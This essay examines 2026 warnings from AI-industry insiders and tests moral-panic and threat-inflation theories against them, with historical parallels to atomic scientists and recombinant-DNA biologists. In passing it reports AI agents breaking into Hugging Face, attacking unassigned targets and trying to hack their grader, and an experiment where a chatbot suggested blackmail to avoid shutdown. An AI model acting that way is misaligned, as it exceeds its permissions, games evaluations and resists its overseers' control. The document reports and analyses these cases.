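Two years later, staff signed openly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement on tools for slowing AI down, lists 1,171 employees of frontier companies as signatories, slightly fewer than Fortune counted. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research, and that progress would then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The signatories included Leike, Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

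An Anthropic employee risks little by signing alongside the chief executive. The request was also mild, since the signatories wanted the means to slow down but didn't ask anyone to use them yet. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

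### Five days in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon said researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Unlike Leike, he left the industry.

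The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc takes this to mean that the company is not on a path to finding a plan. That is a little stronger than what Hubinger wrote, which leaves open the possibility that the company is on track.

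As Axios noted, Hinton and Musk had given numbers similar to Hubinger's for years. But Hubinger was still in his job, which was to solve a problem that he said nobody at Anthropic yet knew how to solve. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Some readers thought Hubinger's reply was a blunder, and others thought it was marketing.

In the same week, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. He wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

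Then the executives spoke. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the timetable for Saturday 12 September, in US Eastern time:

- 10 a.m.: Amodei published an essay of about 3,800 words calling for slower development.
- 11 a.m.: Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right."
- 12.30 p.m.: Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".
- 7 p.m.: Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work.

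Musk had signed the pause letter, so Berkowitz is wrong to add that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Saturday was a bigger step for Altman and Hassabis than for Musk, because they had signed neither that letter nor the 2025 superintelligence statement.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation, a process known in the field as recursive self-improvement. He thought that, left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

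Amodei's other reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and they tried to hack the program that was grading them. Some sacrificed themselves for the group. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He declined to treat the episode as one company's failure, because Anthropic and others had had similar, milder incidents.

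He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each company gives outside experts the kind of access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks already work with resident supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for the others.
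2. Coordination among democracies. Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and find ways to verify them.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It doesn't require anyone to stop training models. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". But researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes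 wrong.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. But he also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. He has put that lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so the second step could gain a year at most, which is the least he hoped for. Anything more would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead, which is one reason he supports limits on exports of advanced chips.

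Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse and granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. He objected to the industry regulating itself, particularly under the guidance of the company that was winning the race. His objection is close to Coxon's complaint about private companies making the decision alone. Amodei's plan partly answers this objection, since he wanted governments to make the other companies accept evaluators, but on 12 September the only commitment in force was one Anthropic had made to itself.

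### After the endorsements

None of the three replies that Saturday included a date or an amount. In an interview released the same day, Altman did say that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

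On 29 September President Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among those present. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, and later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

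Companies kept releasing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes frequent updates from OpenAI and Google, and lists four new Anthropic models between September and 9 November. These releases didn't break any promises, because pacing as Amodei defined it allows new models. The public therefore can't tell from a list of releases whether a company is pacing itself, and must rely on evaluators with inside access.

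One such group was METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. That autumn, at Anthropic's invitation, it reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that help from AI was much of the reason. So two months after its chief executive called for a slower pace, Anthropic was improving its models faster than it had in 2025. He had said that this speed-up was what alarmed him, so it doesn't show that he was insincere.

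### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if the work wasn't going well enough by January.

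The delay comes before the model exists, much earlier than the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, suggests. Rojas reports that Anthropic had separately held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, programs that detect attempts at misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it did more tests. Dozens of technical employees had already moved from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were about to follow.

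Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he said in a footnote that smaller-scale research would continue and make up some, though far from all, of the lost time. METR's estimate gives a rough sense of scale. Even if all of Anthropic's research had stopped for six weeks, a company working at double speed would still make about 21 months' worth of progress at the previous year's pace in twelve months.

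The announcement was part of a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Amodei (2026) turned his September plan into an outline for a law. He listed five principles and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily as first steps towards them.

| Principle | What Amodei wants in law | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Compulsory assessments, including for training runs inside a company | Published its own risk reports |
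| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government agencies or by organisations they license | Invited METR to review internal data and interview staff |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next | A trial wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or release past set levels of capability without better safety | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

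The waiting period is the most original of these. When each model helps to build a better one, the danger is that the cycles keep getting shorter. A compulsory wait sets a minimum length for each cycle. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. Two weeks will hardly slow a company that needs months to train a frontier model, so for now the trial does more to test the procedure than to slow development. Amodei presented it as experimental, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

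Amodei also wanted the federal law to be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he didn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points but didn't share Amodei's underlying optimism. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Anthropic hopes to set a standard that others will copy, but if that standard is far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, the company has sped up the race for little benefit.

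Amodei still rejects a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he didn't say what evidence would persuade it.

### Executives who reject the warnings

Many industry leaders think these warnings are wrong or harmful. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios about AI negative and "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Nine years later, Zuckerberg's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement and wrote of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

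Jensen Huang has been the most persistent critic. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to Huang, Amodei thought AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that safe development happens in the open, where other people can inspect it. Amodei called Huang's account of his position an outrageous lie and said he had never argued that only Anthropic should build the technology.

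In January 2026 Huang said on a podcast that respected people had done a lot of damage by telling a story about the end of the world. He argued that such talk scares off the investment that would make AI safer. He has a point that safety improves partly through building and testing, which is also why Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have been wasted. But his argument is weaker against the September 2026 plan, under which companies would keep building models and spend more of their time testing them.

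Huang has a stake too, because Nvidia sells chips to the companies that build AI and would sell fewer if they slowed down. Amodei also wants to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

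## Whether panic and inflation models can explain alarm from insiders

New Humanist, a British magazine, tried in its winter 2025 issue to apply a theory of moral panic to fears about AI. It cast some AI safety experts as the elite who stir up the fear, and either superintelligence or the companies building it as the folk devil, the figure whom everyone blames. The theory works well enough for a campaigner who has never built an AI system, but badly for Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies and would have to be both a member of the elite and part of the folk devil.

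Each panic model includes someone who raises the alarm, someone who takes the blame and someone who gains. An insider might fit a model as it stands, fit it only with one extra assumption, or not fit it at all.

### Experts who diagnose their own work

In Cohen's account of moral panics, accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. In his 2002 introduction he added that the feared thing often looks harmless, so experts have to explain the danger. His example is a rock song whose lyrics somebody must decode to show how they led to a school massacre. Hinton's warning has much the same form. A chatbot that helps with homework doesn't look like a threat to humanity, so an expert has to explain why a system with goals might seek control.

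But experts of this kind usually comment after the event. When two students murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, journalists asked sociologists, psychologists and criminologists to explain it. Cohen notes that such experts ritually begin by putting things in perspective, for instance by pointing out that schools are still the safest place for children. Hinton and Bengio instead raised the alarm themselves, while colleagues such as LeCun offered reassurance.

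They were also talking about their own work, whereas Cohen's experts explain other people's deviance. The closest to an insider in Cohen's introduction is the father of Leah Betts, an 18-year-old who died after taking an ecstasy tablet in 1995. He and his wife became instant authorities on drugs, and newspapers were still quoting him five years later. But their authority came from having suffered harm, while Bengio's comes from having helped to make technology that might cause harm.

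The folk devil is a bigger problem for the model. Cohen's suitable enemy is a soft target with little power, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Garland argues that when targets can answer back, a moral panic tends to turn into a culture war, with outrage on both sides. AI itself would be a softer target, since software can't sue or lobby. But if the software is the folk devil, the model no longer explains why the software's makers are the ones complaining.

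It isn't clear that extinction is a moral threat. Sociologists of moral panic distinguish moral threats from material, or physical, ones, as in *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic*, and an AI that kills everyone would clearly be a material threat. Garland thinks a true moral panic also involves soul-searching and a feeling that the trouble is a symptom of something deeper. Amodei expresses some of this when he worries that humanity may not be mature enough for the power it is about to receive.

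In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, then at that Washington think tank, traces the fear of AI partly to a loss of faith in democratic societies' ability to manage change, after the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and several lost wars. This explanation is plausible, but it is open to an objection that Garland reports from the sociologist Paul Rock, that writers on moral panic often fail to show that the background anxiety exists or that it caused the alarm. It also can't explain why Turing and Wiener had the same worry decades earlier. Lewis also suggests that the atomic bomb led people to expect catastrophe from technology, an explanation that fits Wiener better.

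### What counts as an interest

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's interest-group model explains insiders' alarm more easily, because it starts with professions, activists and agencies. Critcher describes how the sociologist Joel Best used similar ideas to study the American campaign over missing children. Best thought the people making claims were trying to win "ownership" of the problem by setting its agenda. AI researchers who define the danger as an alignment problem likewise define it as one that AI researchers must solve.

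To apply the model to a builder, one has to show that the builder gains from the alarm itself, not only that the builder is rich or that AI is profitable. If Anthropic would have made just as much money had Amodei kept quiet, it had no interest in his warnings in the sense that matters here. The alarm should also follow the interest, so that people warn more when they gain from it and less when they stop gaining. The model can apply even if nobody is lying. The activists who exaggerated the number of missing children, for example, presumably cared about missing children.

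Builders differ a great deal in what they stand to gain from warning about AI. Hinton is retired from Google and has no safety laboratory to fund, so it's hard to say what he gains. Safety researchers have a more obvious interest. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on non-profits and grants concerned with existential risk, creating a supply of people who went on to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the US government.

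Safety teams also compete with other teams inside a company for computing power and staff. Jan Leike complained in 2024 that his team at OpenAI couldn't get enough computing power. By November 2026, Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. A safety team can therefore gain from alarm even when its employer doesn't. This may be the model's most useful insight, because critics often treat an AI company as if everyone in it wanted the same thing.

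Critics usually allege that the warnings serve the company's interest. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks had again accused Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. The article also reported a complaint that Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI and so helped the opponents of new data centres. The two charges are hard to reconcile because Anthropic needs data centres as much as its rivals do. For the warnings to serve its interest, the rules would have to help the company more than the hostility hurts it. They might, but anyone who uses the interest-group model has to show that, and showing that a rule would hurt competitors isn't enough.

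### An elite with something to hide

The elite-engineered model has stricter conditions, because the elite must know that the danger is exaggerated and use it as a distraction. AI companies do have problems from which they might want to distract people. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a growing backlash over the strain that data centres put on local resources, and wrote that worries about electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the midterm elections.

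If the warnings were meant to distract people from all this, they haven't worked very well. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The warnings could still have been intended as a distraction. But Amodei's January essay also warned that AI could put a great many people out of work, which draws attention to one of the problems the warnings were supposedly meant to hide. And Altman first warned about AI before he had an AI company with problems to hide.

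The elite-engineered model also requires evidence of what executives privately believe. Evan Hubinger's statement that his colleagues earnestly fear human extinction is some evidence against the model, though a dishonest company would want its staff to say the same. Internal messages in which executives laughed at the danger would be much better evidence for it. Without such evidence, the model can't explain alarm about AI any better than it explained the panic in Boise, where it rested on one reporter's account of what some rich men wanted.

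### Why an AI company is unlike an arms maker

Theorists of threat inflation recognise that some suppliers profit from fear. An arms maker, for example, can sell more missile defences by exaggerating an enemy's missiles. AI companies have the opposite incentive, to play down the danger, because the danger comes from their own product.

Suppose a buyer believes that a threat would cost them an amount T. A defence that removes a fraction r of the threat is worth r × T to them, so an arms maker who convinces them that the threat is twice as large doubles the value of the defence. An AI model brings the buyer some benefit B but also adds a fraction h of the threat, so it is worth B − h × T. The larger the seller makes T seem, the less the model is worth to the buyer, so by this reasoning an AI company should play down the danger.

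However, h may be tiny. People can avoid the risk that Hinton's car will roll over by refusing to get in, but everyone is exposed to the risk from AI whether or not they buy it, and one more subscription hardly changes the chance of extinction. A customer who fully believes the warning can therefore keep subscribing, and the company loses few sales.

Governments differ from nervous customers because their decisions apply to everyone at once and can cost a company far more. In June 2026, the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, within days of its release (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*).

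The arithmetic helps to explain how a builder can talk about extinction and stay in business, but not what the builder gains from doing so. The arms maker profits because its product is a remedy for the danger. An AI company can be in that position only if it also sells a remedy, for example by offering careful AI as the answer to careless AI. It would then be like a firm that makes both missiles and missile defences. Exaggerating the danger could raise the value of its product, but only if buyers thought the danger came mainly from other companies' AI.

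### Moving the danger to a rival or to China

Many AI builders talk as if the dangerous AI would belong to someone else, and this is the strongest reason to think that panic and inflation models can explain their warnings. A builder who talks this way is warning about an outside enemy, as officials do in Kaufmann's account of the Iraq war, rather than about his own product, and he stands to gain if people believe him.

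In 2016 Musk accused Google DeepMind of having a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy that could lead to an AI dictatorship. New Humanist points out that he now asks people to trust his own company, xAI, with superintelligence. Anthropic began with a similar judgement. Several former employees told Nolan that its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with so powerful a technology. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes Jacob Coxon as saying that people at Anthropic still believe "no one else will act responsibly", so they must do it themselves.

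China fits the role of foreign enemy even better, since many American officials already see it as one. Amodei wants democracies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. The Daily AI Digest notes that Anthropic has also accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of "distillation attacks", meaning that they copied its models by training their own on the answers. The same newsletter reports that OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to China that were producing posts about the electricity costs of American data centres. OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had caught on, but it had still connected a local American grievance with a foreign power.

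The usual models can explain such warnings without much trouble, but that doesn't mean the builders are exaggerating. A rival may really be careless, and the Chinese government may really misuse AI.

Warnings about the speaker's own models are a better test, though some of these also have an outside enemy. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts whose owners had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This warning was about Anthropic's own product, but it cast users as the villains. Anthropic also told investors in its share prospectus, which Nolan quotes, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of anything, because companies list everything that could go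 wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Other warnings do not blame an outsider. Anthropic published an experiment in which its own chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had similar, milder incidents, although he could have blamed a careless competitor. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

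A sceptic could answer that these admissions do Anthropic little harm and make its criticism of rivals more believable. That may be true, but Hinton's argument about subgoals applies to any sufficiently capable system, whoever builds it. Someone who accepts it for DeepSeek's models has no reason to reject it for Claude, unless Anthropic has solved a problem that Hubinger says it hasn't. The idea that builders place the danger elsewhere therefore explains their warnings about terrorists, reckless competitors and authoritarian states, but not their warnings that people could lose control of AI in general, which were what made their alarm puzzling.

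### The company on both sides

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI first, even though it warned that such AI might escape human control and leave a few people with too much power. They accused the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories six days after the statement was published.

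The Center for AI Safety had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Four of Anthropic's co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Three and a half years later, the Center was collecting signatures against Anthropic.

On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people, including Coxon, demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

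Becker's theory easily fits the demonstrators, who were campaigning for a rule against something they thought was wrong. The company they were shouting at, Anthropic, is harder to place. Garland's modern folk devils fight back by insisting that their conduct is normal and valuable, whereas Anthropic accepts that its work is dangerous and denies only that it is doing the work recklessly. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson says the company has always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". In June, Anthropic had itself asked for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety.

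The signatories' charge of recklessness also depends on Anthropic's warning, because there would be much less wrong with racing to build self-improving AI if it could never escape human control. Yet many signatories don't share the fear. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists AI safety researchers and AI ethicists among the signatories, but also accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, signed the same text as Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc. Soares presumably objects that Anthropic is building superintelligence, while Verdon presumably objects that the company is frightening people about it.

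The statement is worded loosely enough to suit both people who think Anthropic is too alarmist and people who think it isn't alarmed enough. It complains that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which is close to what Sacks says, and Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too many rules. But according to Constantin, when the Center for AI Safety announced the statement, it said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A company could do both, on different bills. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many signatories hold each view.

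Some of the signatories also build AI. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face. Here some of the developers whose AI Anthropic has often described as dangerous are making the same charge against Anthropic's.

### Campaigners, funders and the press as carriers

Insiders may start an alarm that others then spread much further. In Hall's account of the alarm over mugging, journalists took their definition of the problem from police and judges. Critcher adds that newspapers put what officials said into their readers' everyday language, then presented their own reactions to the officials as public opinion. AI companies are in a similar position to the police in Hall's account. They know far more than anyone else about what their models do, so reporters and campaigners depend on them to learn about the danger.

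Anthropic's blackmail experiment went through this kind of translation. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that his video about it had flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. The newspapers Cohen studied exaggerated the Mods and Rockers in much the same way, although Spartz based his change on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper.

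He was speaking to people who the movement hopes will do the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship for experienced content creators, who had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's impact on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for one video it paid someone else to make with it. Creators who carry these warnings don't always believe them. The YouTube star Hank Green, whose science show carried an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

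These campaigners are moral entrepreneurs with funding, some of it connected to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in the company. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the campaigners aren't trying to help AI laboratories. But he thought many of them might be too cosy with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

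The November statement is some evidence that they aren't Anthropic's publicists. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, both signed it. The statement called Anthropic unsafe the day before the company was due to sell shares to the public, which its publicists would be unlikely to do.

It's hard to say how much of the alarm has reached the public. In YouGov polls cited by New Humanist, the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023. But ChatGPT came out between those polls, so people may have been reacting to the product as much as to the warnings. Anger about data centres and electricity bills comes instead from things people can see near their homes. The grassroots model describes that anger quite well, but it describes the fear of extinction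 badly, because that fear started with experts and still hasn't displaced more ordinary worries.

Orben's cycle of technology panics, in which politicians hand a public worry to scientists, also needs a change. Governments chose Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report* after he had helped to raise the worry. One can see this as circular, since the same person raises the alarm and then assesses it, or as governments asking somebody who knew the subject.

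### A verdict for each model

| Model | Does it explain insiders' alarm? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moral crusade | Only how it spreads | It fits campaigners and demonstrators, but not a company that warns about its own work |
| Moral panic | Partly | It has a role for experts, but not for experts who start the alarm and helped to make the feared thing. The folk devil is powerful and half agrees with the charge |
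| Grassroots panic | No | It fits anger about data centres and bills better |
| Elite-engineered panic | No, on present evidence | It requires proof that executives know the danger is exaggerated |
| Interest-group panic | Yes, for some insiders | It fits safety teams that gain staff and money from alarm, and fits Hinton poorly |
| Technology panic | Partly | Politicians do turn to scientists, but some of those scientists raised the alarm |
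| Threat inflation | Partly | It can cover warnings about rivals and China, but not warnings that any builder could lose control |

The interest-group model fits best because it doesn't require an outside enemy or a lie. It is also the easiest of the seven to satisfy. Almost every profession has some interest in the problems it works on, so a good fit here is weak evidence for the model.

Insiders' alarm can fit a model of panic or threat inflation perfectly and still be justified. A fear counts as a panic, or a threat as inflated, when the fear is out of proportion to the danger, and nobody can work that out from who is afraid. Builders know more about AI than most people, which is a reason to trust them, and often have a larger financial stake in it, which is a reason not to, but nobody can tell from either how dangerous the technology is.

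Lewis skips this step in his essay for CSIS. He writes that the question about predictions of an AI catastrophe is not whether they are right, "since they are not", and then asks why people make them. His evidence is a list of earlier predictions that failed, including one that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 then killed 7 million by Lewis's own count, so that prediction is a poor example of a false alarm.

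Garland explains that arguments about proportion are hard to settle because people are usually judging what might happen as well as what has happened. With AI, most of the feared harm is still in the future. But Garland thinks evidence can settle at least the factual part, and he gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics and set out to show that fears about child pornography on the internet were another panic. Jenkins looked at what was online, which would have been the same whoever had raised the alarm, and decided that he had been wrong and that people had neglected a real problem.

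## Earlier cases of inventors and industries warning about their own work

Physicists and biologists warned about their own work decades before AI's builders did. Dan Hendrycks compared the extinction-risk statement of 2023 to the warnings of the atomic scientists, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The law professor Ryan Calo asked in Undark that year why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". Earlier cases in which the heads of an industry's leading companies warned that their own product might cause a catastrophe are much harder to find, and several industries have done the opposite.

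### The atomic scientists

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, sent the US government a secret report on how to use it. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, because other countries would then hardly trust an American proposal to ban such weapons. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the world's nations in a desert or on a barren island.

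Their larger aim was international control. Governments could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, or allow unlimited production and account for every pound. If control looked hopeless, the scientists thought the United States should delay even a demonstration, to lengthen its lead before the arms race began. Amodei's 2026 plan also depends on how large a lead the United States has over its rivals.

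The committee expected people to find it strange that scientists who had started work on the weapon didn't want to use it. It explained that they had started because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, and Germany had since surrendered. In 1939 Leo Szilard, one of the committee's seven members, was among the physicists who, as Time's *DOOMSDAY* recalls, asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. That year he and Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. By the spring of 1945 Szilard had changed his mind and was trying to restrain the project. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but failed to persuade him.

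None of the seven was selling a bomb, and the law barred them from making their case publicly. But they did have a stake in their field. They wanted controls to leave as much freedom for peaceful nuclear research as safety allowed, and they thought delay made sense only if the government gave the research ample support in the meantime.

The government rejected their advice. Other builders of the bomb also disagreed with them, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom Hinton used to paraphrase when people asked him why he worked on something dangerous. Oppenheimer sat on a scientific panel that could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the committee advising President Truman reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. In August the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An American plan for international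 control failed at the United Nations the following year.

The report's forecasts were good where they can be checked. The scientists wrote that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But they also doubted that fear of retaliation would prevent an attack, and thought that without an agreement the only protection was to scatter America's cities and industries. The United States did not scatter its cities, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

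People disagree about how much danger nuclear weapons still pose. James Lewis, who dismisses the fear of AI in his CSIS essay, calls them the only technology ever to pose an existential risk, and thinks that smaller arsenals have reduced it. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Chicago's atomic scientists founded in 1945, set its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever before (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The Clock reflects a panel's judgement, not a measurement, but we also can't infer how likely a nuclear war was from eighty years without one.

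### The biologists who stopped

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg hadn't seen any real danger, but he couldn't rule it out, so he postponed the work. Two years later Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a simple way to combine genes from different sources, forming recombinant DNA, and copy them in bacteria. Worried colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate.

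Berg led the committee that replied. Its letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the delay might mean losing some worthwhile research.

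Berg later remarked that scientists had sounded the alarm, rather than the politicians, religious groups or journalists one might expect. Theorists of moral panic would also have expected the alarm to come from those groups, so AI isn't the first exception to their models.

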